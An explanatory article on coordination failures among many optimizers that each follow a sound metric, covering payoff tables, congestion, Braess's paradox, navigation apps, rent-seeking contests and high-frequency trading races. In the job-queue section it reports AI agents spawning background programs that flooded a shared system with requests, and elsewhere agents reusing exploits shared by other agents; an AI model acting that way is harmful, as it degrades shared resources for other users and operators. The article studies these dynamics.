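# Coordination failure among many optimizers that each pursue a sound individual metric

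## What is a coordination failure, and how does it differ from a bad metric?

A coordination failure is an outcome that several parties produce by choosing independently, when a different set of available choices would have served the same goals better. The term comes from economics and game theory. The standard example is a traffic jam, which no driver wanted even though most had a decent reason for taking that road. The subject has spread to computer science because software now makes many such choices for people. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a rise in interactions between AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as imminent, at a time when institutions still assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

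An *optimizer* is a person, firm, program or AI agent that chooses its actions to improve some measure, called its *metric*. It acts on behalf of a *principal*, who may be the optimizer itself. The metric stands in for the principal's goal, usually because the goal is hard to measure. When a commuter follows a navigation app, the app is the optimizer, the commuter is the principal and predicted travel time is the metric. The commuter's goal is less precise, such as getting to work on time and in a tolerable mood.

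A metric can fail even with only one optimizer. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes it as a breakdown in the link between a goal and its proxy. One of the paper's examples is a teacher who changes test scores, which raises the metric without students learning anything.

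A coordination failure can occur without such a breakdown. Here, a metric is *sound* if it tracks its principal's interest well as long as everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. The app's metric is sound if, given this morning's traffic, the route with the fewest predicted minutes is the quickest. The altered test scores fail that standard because the metric diverges from the goal even when nobody else changes their behaviour. Sound metrics can still cause trouble because other people's behaviour rarely stays fixed, and it often changes for the same reasons as the first optimizer's.

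The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the condition with a traveller who must choose among three bridges. One is safe, one lies under a cliff and has a 10% chance of death by falling rock, and one has cobras on it and a 20% chance of death. Risk of death is a good metric for this choice. But suppose an armed pursuer is on the far bank and will wait at whichever bridge she expects the traveller to use. The traveller can no longer rely on the ranking to choose a bridge, because the pursuer is most likely to watch the safest one.

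Coordination can fail even when the parties are not hostile to each other. The same entry retells an episode from the Battle of Delium in ancient Greece. A soldier reasons that if the defence is going to hold, his own contribution will probably make no difference, and if it is going to break, staying is even more dangerous. Either way, he is better off running. His reasoning is correct for any fixed behaviour of his comrades. But they are all in the same position, so they all run and lose the battle, even if every one of them would have preferred that all stand and fight.

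Testing an optimizer alone before release can expose a bad metric of the Goodhart kind. A sound metric passes that test every time, and the harm from a coordination failure appears only when several optimizers act together. One could argue that a metric that leads an army to rout is also a bad metric, because the soldier should have counted his effect on the others. Whether a richer metric would repair such failures has no single answer.

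### Manheim's five failure modes

Manheim and Garrabrant dealt mostly with a single regulator acting on a system and left the wider dynamics among many parties for later work. Manheim took these up in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018, in print 2019). He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances behaves in ways that damage its own outcome because of what other agents do. This can happen without malice and without the whole system breaking.

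He sorts these failures into five modes:

- **Accidental steering.** Several agents together push a system somewhere at least one of them did not anticipate, and metrics that used to work stop working. Manheim's example is a pair of simple pricing bots on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
- **Coordination failure.** Agents "clash despite having potentially compatible goals".
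- **Adversarial misalignment.** An opponent exploits gaps in the victim's picture of the system, as a chess engine does when it picks the openings its rival plays worst.
- **Input spoofing and filtering.** An opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. Some traders post orders that they intend to cancel.
- **Goal co-option.** An opponent tampers with the machinery on which the victim runs or relies.

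Accidental steering and coordination failure matter most here because they can happen among parties who wish each other well, while spoofing, co-option and adversarial misalignment all need an opponent. Manheim does not fully separate accidental steering from coordination failure. He classifies overfishing as accidental steering but also calls it a type of coordination failure.

His definition of coordination failure is also too loose, because "clash" doesn't specify how much worse the outcome was, or compared with what. His formal models help a little. In one, agents waste funds bidding against each other for a fixed resource, and in a variant they do so even though their goals are identical. Game theory has simpler tools for specifying both the loss and the baseline.

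### Three payoff tables

In each table below, one optimizer picks a row and the other picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice. The first number in each cell is what the row player gets, and the second is what the column player gets. The *group outcome* is the combined result for all principals under a stated rule, here the sum of the two numbers. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no optimizer can gain by changing only its own.

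The best-known table is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who are both worse off if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a gentler version, in which Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each person's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other's cap is worth 2.

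| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. So he keeps, and by the same reasoning so does she. Their total is 2, when both giving would have made it 4, and both keeping is the only Nash equilibrium. The cause is an *externality*, an effect of one optimizer's action on others that its own metric does not include. When Bill keeps his cap, he gains 1 and Rose loses 2, but his metric includes only his gain.

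Judging by the table, one remedy is to change what each of them stands to gain or lose. A fine of more than 1 for keeping a cap makes giving the better choice in both columns. An enforceable contract to swap would also work, as would a metric under which Bill counted Rose's loss as his own. People who hope to solve the problem with better individual metrics start from this last option.

The stag hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, has a different structure. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone.

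| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two stable outcomes. If both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, neither wants to switch alone, although both would be better off hunting the stag. The hunters have no temptation to cheat, but they lack confidence in each other. With these numbers, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if a hunter thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above three in four, since 4 times that chance must exceed a certain 3. If both put that chance at 70%, they will hunt hares indefinitely. The right remedy therefore seems to be a believable promise or a history of turning up, rather than a fine.

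In a crowding game, players succeed only if they choose differently from each other. Suppose two delivery drivers approach a street with two loading bays, and neither can see the other. A driver who gets a bay alone receives a payoff of 2. If both drivers pick the same bay, they block each other and get nothing.

| | Second takes north bay | Second takes south bay |
|---|---|---|
| **First takes north bay** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
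| **First takes south bay** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The drivers want the same thing and have no reason to distrust each other, but the table doesn't determine who should go where. If each tosses a coin, they collide half the time and average 1 apiece. Advice that is sound for a single van ("take the north bay, it's closer") causes a collision if both drivers follow it. The natural remedy is any way to distinguish the vans, such as a rule that the van arriving from the east takes the north bay.

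### Is this only a large prisoner's dilemma?

Manheim presented his paper to AI safety researchers in a forum post, *Multi Agent Overoptimization and Embedded Agent World Models*. One commenter objected that coordination failures seem like "a particular kind of (large scale) prisoner's dilemma", and asked how Manheim's work related to what game theory, political science and law already offered. The commenter argued that overfishing would still happen even if everyone knew exactly what it would lead to, which raises the question of why a theory should focus on agents who know little about each other.

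Manheim argues in the post that game theory relies on too strong an assumption, which is that players have common knowledge of one another's objectives. This means that each player knows the others' objectives, knows that the others know them, and so on. Real agents use simplified models of the world, which may leave out much of what other agents want. Manheim argues that without the assumption, new failures appear that affect even agents who are trying to cooperate.

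Both are right, but about different cases. Some failures happen because the optimizers don't know enough about one another and end once they do, while others come from incentives and persist even when everyone knows everything.

In one of Manheim's models of accidental steering, agents fail to coordinate only because they lack information. Several agents share a goal whose value rises with the sum of their efforts until that sum passes a threshold, after which the same efforts subtract from it. No agent can see the others' efforts. For example, with ten agents and a threshold of 100, the goal gains 100 if each agent contributes 10. If each then raises its effort to 11, which would look harmless to any one of them, the total is 110 and the goal loses 110. The agents all want the shared goal to do well, so they would stop at 100 if they could see the running total.

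Publishing information doesn't help Bill and Rose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma points out that the argument for each keeping their cap requires only that they know their own payoffs, and it stays valid if they also know each other's. Bill would keep his cap even if he could read Rose's mind. The commenter's point holds for selfish fishing crews, who are in the same position as Bill, but not for crews who share one goal and lack a count of the fish.

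A large group facing a shared cost is not always in a prisoner's dilemma, either. The same entry gives the example of 25 people who all support a proposal that needs 13 votes, and who all find voting a nuisance. If everyone knows how everyone else will vote, there are two equilibria. Either nobody votes, or exactly 13 people do and none of them wants to stay home, because the proposal would then fail. That is closer to a stag hunt than to the cap game. Without that information, each supporter can reason that their own vote is futile if few others vote and superfluous if many do. With little enough information, staying home becomes the better choice whatever the supporter guesses about turnout, and the situation becomes very like the dilemma the commenter had in mind, even though the payoffs have not changed. A lack of information can therefore create an incentive problem, and anyone who looks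 only at the incentives will miss that a head count might have solved it.

Knowing all the payoffs doesn't tell a player what the other player will do. Natalie Gold illustrates this with a game called Hi-Lo in a handbook chapter on team reasoning (the theory that people sometimes ask what *we* should do instead of what *I* should do). Two players each say "high" or "low". They do well if both say high and less well if both say low. Both know this and want the same thing, so it seems obvious that they should say high. But standard game theory cannot recommend high, because low is also the best reply to a partner who says low. Most people choose high without noticing this difficulty. The two vans have a harder problem because their good outcomes are equally good.

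*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same objective fail to achieve it, and *conflict*, in which agents with different objectives miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Members of a team that wins or loses together have the same objective in this sense, but two agents who each want to win a single prize do not. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They warn that conflict may get worse as systems become more capable, because it arises from the objectives themselves.

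They also ran a small experiment that shows miscoordination between individually sound optimizers. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another copy on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Across 40 simulated scenes, the models without this training failed to clear a path in 2, while the specialised pair failed in 31. Each specialised model had learned a convention that works well among drivers who share it. The two could presumably have avoided the failures by communicating beforehand, but the scenes gave them no chance to do so.

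### Would one decision-maker have done better?

These cases suggest a test, which is to ask whether the group outcome would have been better if a single decision-maker with the same goals and all the optimizers' combined information had made every choice. If so, the problem is that the choices were made separately, and it is a coordination failure. If not, the problem has another cause. Ten schools that each drill pupils for a misleading exam would do no better under one head office that knows nothing about learning beyond the exam results, so their problem is a bad metric. Two families who want the same house do not have a coordination failure either, because no decision-maker could give it to both.

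*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) mathematically separates problems of control, where an agent fails its own principal, from problems of cooperation, where agents serve their principals faithfully but do badly together. In the paper's running example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If both take the motorway, congestion lowers the value to 3 each, and if both take the beach road, each gets 0. If the passengers value the trips exactly as the cars do, each car serves its passenger best by taking the motorway, whatever the other car does. Both therefore take it, and the average value is 3. A single dispatcher would send one car down each road, for an average of 4.

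Sourbut and colleagues call this difference of 1 *welfare regret*. It is the best average that any feasible set of choices could achieve, minus the average that the actual choices achieved. Each passenger's private ideal is an empty motorway, worth 6, but they cannot both have one, so measuring against 6 would attribute a shortage of road to the cars' choices. A related quantity, the *price of anarchy*, compares the best possible outcome with the worst Nash equilibrium, which indicates how bad the outcome can be when everybody chooses for themselves.

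In the same example, whether the jam counts as a failure depends on the stated rule for the group outcome. The passenger whom the dispatcher sends along the beach gets 2, down from 3 in the jam. The jam is therefore a failure when judged by the average, but not under a rule that forbids making anyone worse off. If the two make the trip every day and take turns going along the beach, each averages 4 and the jam is a failure by both rules, but somebody has to propose taking turns and both have to keep doing it.

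Sourbut and colleagues prove that a game's only equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible outcome, even when the two agents share their principals' preferences exactly and never make a mistake. In the caps example, if each cap is worth 1 to its owner and 100 to the other person, Bill and Rose each still do better by keeping their own cap. Keeping it gets them 101 instead of 100 if the other person gives, and 1 instead of 0 if the other person keeps. So both keep their caps and get 1 each instead of 100, a loss of 99%.

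If a single decision-maker would have done better, we can tell whether ignorance or incentives caused the failure by imagining that every optimizer has all the information but still chooses separately. If the failure persists, incentives caused it. The ten agents near their threshold recover at once, but the two cars don't, and neither do Bill and Rose. The vans recover only if the information includes where the other van is heading.

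Passing the test is not a reason to put someone in charge. The imaginary decision-maker has everyone's information without having to gather it, and has no interests of its own. Real coordinators, including those that researchers have begun to compare with teams of AI agents, have neither advantage.

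## How does congestion arise when everyone picks the best option?

The economist Arthur Cecil Pigou used an example with two roads to explain congestion in 1920. In the version now common in textbooks, both roads connect the same two towns. One is wide and always takes an hour. The other is short but narrow, and its travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and a full hour if all of them do. Every driver wants to arrive as soon as possible.

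The narrow road is faster than the wide one unless every driver is on it, and even then it is no slower. So everyone takes it, and every trip lasts an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road, their trips would still last an hour, but the other half's would last only 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. With a share x of drivers on the narrow road, the average trip takes x · x + (1 − x) · 1 hours, which is lowest at x = ½. Nobody's trip is longer under the even split, so the jam is a failure even by a standard that forbids making anyone worse off.

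Each driver's choice is hard to fault. Suppose 1,000 drivers are split evenly between the two roads, and one on the wide road considers switching. The narrow road would then carry 501 cars and take 30.06 minutes, so the switch saves this driver 29.94 minutes. It also adds 0.06 minutes, or just under four seconds, to each of the 500 other trips on the narrow road. Those delays total 30 minutes, so the group's total travel time barely changes. Each later switch saves the driver less time and delays the others more. Once 998 cars are on the narrow road, the next driver to join saves under four seconds and adds almost an hour to the others' combined travel time.

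All these drivers read the travel times correctly and chose the faster road. Their metric is sound, but it leaves out the delay they cause to others, which is an externality like Rose's loss when Bill keeps his cap. A charge equal to the cost of that delay would bring back the even split.

The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest feasible total. For Pigou's roads it is 1 divided by 0.75, or 4/3. It is never higher than that in a road network of any size, provided travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. This gives some support to letting drivers choose their own routes.

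Individual route choice wastes more time on real roads, because they tend to flow freely until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply. Suppose the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours instead of x. Everyone would still take it and need an hour. But if only 79% of the drivers took it, they would arrive in about five and a half minutes, and the average trip across both roads would take 17 minutes. The price of anarchy is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper.

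### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess noticed that adding a road to a network can make every journey slower. In a widely taught example from *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012), 4,000 drivers go from A to B each morning, through either C or D.

| Link | Minutes when x cars use it |
|---|---|
| A to C | x/100 |
| C to B | 45 |
| A to D | 45 |
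| D to B | x/100 |

If 3,000 drivers go through C and 1,000 through D, the trips take 75 and 55 minutes respectively (Nowé, 2012, *Selfish routing*). Drivers therefore move from C to D until 2,000 are on each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who then changed routes would be the 2,001st car on the other one and would need 65.01 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

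Now the city opens a link from C to D that is free and so fast that it takes no time at all. To find the new equilibrium, check what a single driver would do at each point:

1. From the even split, a driver who goes A–C–D–B needs 20 minutes to reach C, nothing for the link and 20.01 minutes from D to B. That is about 40 minutes instead of 65, so the driver switches.
2. This stays attractive as others follow. A driver at A can reach D directly in 45 minutes, or through C in at most 40, since even all 4,000 cars on the road from A to C would slow it only to 40. Going to C first is better whatever the others do.
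3. At C, the road straight to B takes 45 minutes. The link and the road from D to B take at most 40 together, so the link is also better whatever the others do.
4. All 4,000 drivers end up on A–C–D–B, and each needs 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.
5. Going back doesn't help. With everyone else on the new route, A–C–B takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, and so does A–D–B.

The free road has made every driver's trip 15 minutes longer. They could all agree to ignore it and return to 65 minutes, but then any one of them could save 25 minutes by breaking the agreement. This is the cap game with 4,000 players, and better information about the traffic would not change what any of them does. In laboratory experiments with such networks, players' route choices converge on the equilibrium whether or not they can see what everyone else chose.

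A dispatcher who controlled every car would still use the link, sending 500 cars over it and 1,750 along each of the old routes. The average trip would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened. But the 500 drivers on the link would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, so most drivers would have a longer trip than before the link opened and would need some persuading to accept the plan.

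A trial with one car would not have revealed the problem. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a version with smaller numbers in which the new road also gets slower with use. The road cuts a lone traveller's time from 61 units to 31, but when six travellers each choose their fastest path, it raises the time from 83 units to 92 for each of them.

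If the link had always existed but drivers had forgotten about it, telling all of them about it would have the same effect as building it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2018) call this an informational Braess' paradox, in which people who learn about additional routes end up with longer trips, and they identify the road layouts in which it cannot happen.

### Swinging together between two roads

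In the examples so far, the drivers settle into a stable but bad pattern. Congestion can also arise when a good pattern exists but drivers keep overshooting it because they all respond to the same information at the same time.

Wolpert and Tumer give an example with two routers, the machines that direct data through a network. Each has one packet to send. A shared link costs 1 if it carries one packet and 8 if it carries two, and each router also has a private link that costs 2. Each router reads the cost of the empty shared link as 1, so both use it, and the total cost is 8. Using both private links would have cost 4, and sending one packet on the shared link and the other on a private link would have cost 3. Both routers read the shared link correctly, but their readings were out of date as soon as both acted on them.

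With a steady stream of drivers, the same mistake can repeat and grow. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, model two identical roads with cars arriving at a constant rate. Drivers see a reported travel time for each road, t₁ and t₂, and the share that takes road 1 is

e^(−t₁) / (e^(−t₁) + e^(−t₂)).

When drivers choose between two roads, most pick the one that looks faster in traffic reports. If the reports are current, any imbalance corrects itself, because the busier road looks slower and attracts fewer cars. If the reports are old, drivers keep choosing the road that used to be emptier well after it has become the fuller one. Once the reports show the change, drivers start to overshoot in the other direction.

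With a short delay, these swings shrink and traffic returns to an even split, but beyond a critical delay they grow. In one of the paper's runs, traffic is at about 85% of what the two roads can carry, and a load of 0.88 on each road would be stable. But when a swing pushes a road's load past 2.55, cars leave it more slowly than they arrive, and it jams. Nearly all new drivers then choose the other road, which jams as well. Because the roads are identical, drivers would have avoided the jams by choosing at random.

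A metric based on old travel times still passes the test for soundness, because those times would have stayed accurate if everyone else's behaviour had stayed fixed. The delay does harm only because other drivers are reacting too. A forecast can turn out wrong because everyone follows it. In the El Farol problem, for example, a bar is worth visiting only if enough people stay home, so a forecast that it will be quiet is wrong if everyone acts on it.

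This kind of congestion calls for different remedies from Pigou's. Krall and colleagues find that reporting travel times averaged over a longer period can help, because fewer drivers then switch routes at once in response to a brief peak. When the data are nearly current, however, averaging makes congestion worse because it mixes in older data. Informing only some of the drivers also works in the model. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2026) derives a class of traffic reports, for a network of parallel routes, that provably keeps traffic flowing freely and returns it to a single equilibrium after a disturbance, though someone has to choose those reports with all the drivers in mind.

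People may also learn not to overreact. Noussair and Qiao (2026), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, had groups of six choose between two routes. Each group played 40 rounds under each of three conditions, in an order that varied from group to group. In one condition everyone could see how congested both routes had been, in another only half the players could, and in the third players knew only their own costs. The experiment's online appendices (2025) give the average cost per player, counting only the first two conditions that each group played:

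| Who sees past congestion | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Half the group | 4.57 | 4.44 |
| Everybody | 4.72 | 4.34 |

Groups in which everyone was informed did worst at first and best at the end. The number of players on each route also varied most in these groups early on and least later, which fits players overreacting at first and then learning. The differences are only a few percent, and six people who play the same game dozens of times can adapt to one another much more easily than strangers in a city. Still, the result counts against any general claim that shared information makes congestion worse.

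### What navigation apps do to traffic

Navigation apps could cause both kinds of trouble, since they give huge numbers of drivers individually good routes based on similar data. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulates this for the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. The study took typical trips from GPS records, requested routes for them from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services, and ran the trips through a traffic simulator. It raised the share of drivers who followed a given service from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, with ten runs at each step. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors.

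As more drivers followed the apps, traffic gathered on fewer roads. When every driver followed them, 12–14% fewer road segments carried any simulated cars in Florence than without the apps, 10–14% fewer in Rome and 4–7% fewer in Milan.

The effect on carbon dioxide emissions, which reflect congestion and stop-and-go driving, was more mixed. In heavy traffic in Rome, emissions were lowest when 20% of drivers used Bing Maps or, in separate runs, when 40% used Google Maps. At higher adoption, they rose above the level with no app, by 9.1% for Bing Maps and 2.2% for Google Maps. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19–22%. The paper suggests that the apps sent Rome's drivers onto main roads that were already busy, while Milan's main roads had spare capacity.

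In these simulations, navigation apps usually help, and the first users bring most of the benefit, so it is too simple to say that the apps cause traffic jams. Concentrating traffic isn't always harmful either. When Cornacchia and colleagues put a single stream of cars on an artificial grid, emissions kept falling as the cars converged on fewer streets. The benefit levelled off only when they added a second stream that crossed the first.

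The simulation also included a TomTom service that accounts for fuel consumption. It followed much the same pattern as the others, and in Rome its benefit peaked at 70% adoption. Eco-friendly routing is based on the fuel the driver's own car burns, but not the fuel other cars burn while waiting behind it.

The researchers requested routes for typical traffic, so the simulated apps never reacted to the jams they had helped to create. The paper argues that this feedback would probably make the real effects larger. But it could also make them smaller, because an app that detects a jam can send later drivers around it. Krall's model suggests that the outcome depends on how quickly the app detects the jam.

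*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City, found that drivers who followed the app saved an average of 6.5% in travel time compared with their usual routes, at the app's existing share of users. This seems more favourable than the results from Italy but is compatible with them, because it measures only what users gain at one level of adoption. It doesn't show how other drivers are affected or what would happen if more people used the app.

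The best evidence from real roads is a Google experiment described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). Over six months in ten large US cities, Google Maps alternated daily between its normal routing and a modified version. In each city, the modified version penalized roughly 100 congested road segments when choosing routes, which steered drivers towards alternatives with similar travel times. All drivers in a city were switched together, which makes sense because a randomly chosen control group would also have benefited from the emptier roads.

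The change altered the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by around 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all affected segments (0.5% at peak hours), including those that received the diverted traffic. If the usual routes had already been the best ones for the city as a whole, moving so few cars to similar routes should not have made traffic faster. The gains are small, but so was the intervention. It's unclear how much a larger one would achieve, and Google was testing its own product.

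### AI agents at a job queue

Anthropic saw a cruder kind of congestion in an experiment reported in August 2026, in which AI agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that asked the system 30 times a second whether it would take a job. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,500. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs an orderly queue would have processed, so these figures don't measure how much work the agents lost.

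Frequent polling makes sense for a single agent. Suppose ten agents are waiting for a slot, which goes to whichever asks first after it opens. If each asks at random moments about once a second, each has a one in ten chance of getting it. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it sends 30 of the 39 requests that arrive each second and wins about 77% of the slots. It uses almost no extra resources to send these requests, and its principal gets more work done.

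The other nine agents now have less than a 3% chance each, and their best response is to poll just as often. Once all ten poll 30 times a second, each is back to a one in ten chance, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. If it can handle 400 messages a second in total, the capacity left for jobs falls from 390 messages a second to 100. An agent that keeps getting refused also has good reason to poll more often.

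Each agent's metric leaves out the congestion that its requests cause for everyone else, as each driver's does on Pigou's narrow road. Computers that share an internet connection would have the same incentive without congestion control. Pigou's drivers stop gaining from the narrow road once it takes as long as the wide one, but polling has no such natural limit as long as requests take almost no resources to send, because an agent that polls 31 times a second still has an edge over rivals that poll 30 times.

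## Why do many optimizers race for the same opening?

In the job queue, an agent's chance of getting the next slot equaled its share of all the requests, and sending a request took almost no resources. When competing does take significant resources, contestants stop adding effort once a little more would use resources worth more than it is likely to win. Together, they can still use up most of the value of what they are competing for.

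Manheim's model of resource contention starts from the same sharing rule, in which each agent's share of a fixed resource is proportional to what it spends on capturing it. Each agent has limited funds, so spending more on capture leaves less for putting its share to use. Capture only moves the resource from one agent to another, so only the money spent on use can produce something new. Manheim gives the example of scientists seeking grants from a fixed pool. The effort they put into winning grants is lost to research, and the loss is sometimes larger than the benefit of the money.

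Manheim doesn't calculate how much the agents would spend. The economist Gordon Tullock analysed a simpler contest in 1980 that gives an answer. Suppose n contestants compete for a prize worth V. A contestant who spends x while the others together spend Y receives the fraction x/(x + Y) of the prize, and so ends up with

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

Spending slightly more brings in V · Y/(x + Y)² per extra unit. The contestant should therefore keep going until that amount falls to 1, which is what the extra unit costs. If all the contestants are alike, Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx, so the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each contestant then spends

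x = V(n − 1)/n²,

and all of them together spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100, this gives:

| Contestants | Each spends | All spend | Each has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Ten contestants each spend 9, for a total of 90, to divide a prize of 100. If they had each spent 1, they would have divided the prize the same way and kept 9 apiece. But an agreement to spend 1 wouldn't last, because if nine contestants kept to it, the tenth would do best by spending 21, which would win 70% of the prize and leave 49 after costs. When everyone spends 9, a contestant who moves to 8 or 10 ends up with slightly less, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

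Effort and money spent competing for a prize are a loss to the group only if they do nothing but change who wins it. Writing a grant application may improve the research it describes, and the seller keeps the money from a paid bid.

Tullock's contest doesn't by itself explain Manheim's variant, in which agents overspend despite sharing one goal. An agent that valued everyone's payoff equally would treat spending to capture the resource as a pure loss and spend almost nothing. Agents with a shared goal would need another reason to bid against each other, such as each believing that it would use the resource best, or not knowing that the others want the same thing.

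### When the fastest takes everything

In Tullock's contest, a contestant who spends a little more than a rival gets a little more of the prize, whereas in a pure race the first to arrive gets all of it. Suppose two traders pay for faster equipment, and whoever spends more wins 100. If both spend 40, either could win by spending 41. If they push each other up to 100, the winner gains nothing and the loser would have done better to spend nothing. But if one trader spends nothing, the other can win by spending very little, which gives the first a reason to compete again.

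No fixed pair of amounts is stable. In equilibrium, each trader picks an amount at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A trader who spends 30 then beats the rival 30% of the time and wins 30 on average, which only covers the outlay. The same is true of every other amount in the range. The traders spend 50 each on average and together use up the whole prize. Two contestants under Tullock's rule would have used up half of it. In practice, luck reduces the loss because the bigger spender doesn't always arrive first.

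Testing one optimizer alone can make an opening look much better than it will be when many optimizers pursue it. Say an online shop mistakenly lists an item for £40 less than its resale value. If one bot finds the listing, it makes £40 and the shop barely notices. If a thousand bots watch the shop for such mistakes, one still makes £40, but the others have paid to watch for nothing and the shop has to handle all their traffic. The shop may then start checking its prices, which ends the opportunity for everyone. AI agents can also learn about openings quickly from one another. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits other agents had shared.

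### The speed race in stock trading

Financial markets provide the best measurements of such a race. A market maker is a firm that posts prices at which it will buy and sell a share, and it earns the gap between them, called the spread. Suppose it is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when public news raises the share's value to £10.02. Until the market maker changes its quote, anyone can buy the share for 2p less than it is worth. Traders call the old quote *stale* and call trading against it *sniping* or *latency arbitrage*.

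The market maker sends a message to cancel the quote while other firms send orders to buy. Most exchanges process these messages one at a time in the order they arrive. If the market maker and nine other firms react at the same speed, the market maker loses nine times out of ten. It covers these losses with a wider spread, which every investor pays.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the race for speed to the design of the market. Economists already knew that traders with private information could profit at a market maker's expense. Budish and colleagues showed that public information also creates such profits when an exchange runs continuously and handles orders one by one. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and owns the same equipment, one firm's order is handled first, and that firm takes the profit. Each firm therefore has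 a reason to pay for a tiny speed advantage. Firms have bought microwave links between cities, space next to exchanges and on their rooftops, and hardware that runs trading programs faster than software can. Within about a decade, the advantages they competed for shrank from thousandths of a second to millionths and in some cases billionths.

The amount of money at stake was unclear for some time. Budish and colleagues estimated that one such trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. In 2016, an industry lobbyist called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Ordinary market data couldn't show the total because they record completed trades and changes to the list of open orders, but not attempts that arrived too late.

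*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for nine weeks in autumn 2015. The records include failed attempts to buy and to cancel, so they show who lost each race as well as who won.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the loser had reached the exchange slightly earlier, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. The races made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses, so they were mostly racing one another. They also took money from other traders, since they accepted about 80% of the quotes taken in races but had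 posted only about 42% of them.

A typical race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. Together, the races in one share were worth a little over £1,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about half a basis point on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid an average spread of just over three basis points, and the researchers calculate that removing latency arbitrage would cut this cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in share trading worldwide.

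The worldwide figure extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange, so it's a rough guide to scale. It also measures the prize, not what firms spent to win it. Six equal firms competing under Tullock's rule would spend five-sixths of the prize, but these firms are not equal, and the fastest presumably keep more. The loss is relative to an electronic market without the race, so investors may still be better off than before computers took over, since electronic trading as a whole has made trading cheaper.

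### Batch auctions and their trials

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*, held, for example, every tenth of a second. During each interval, the exchange collects orders without executing them. At the end, it finds the price at which supply equals demand, and all trades happen at that price.

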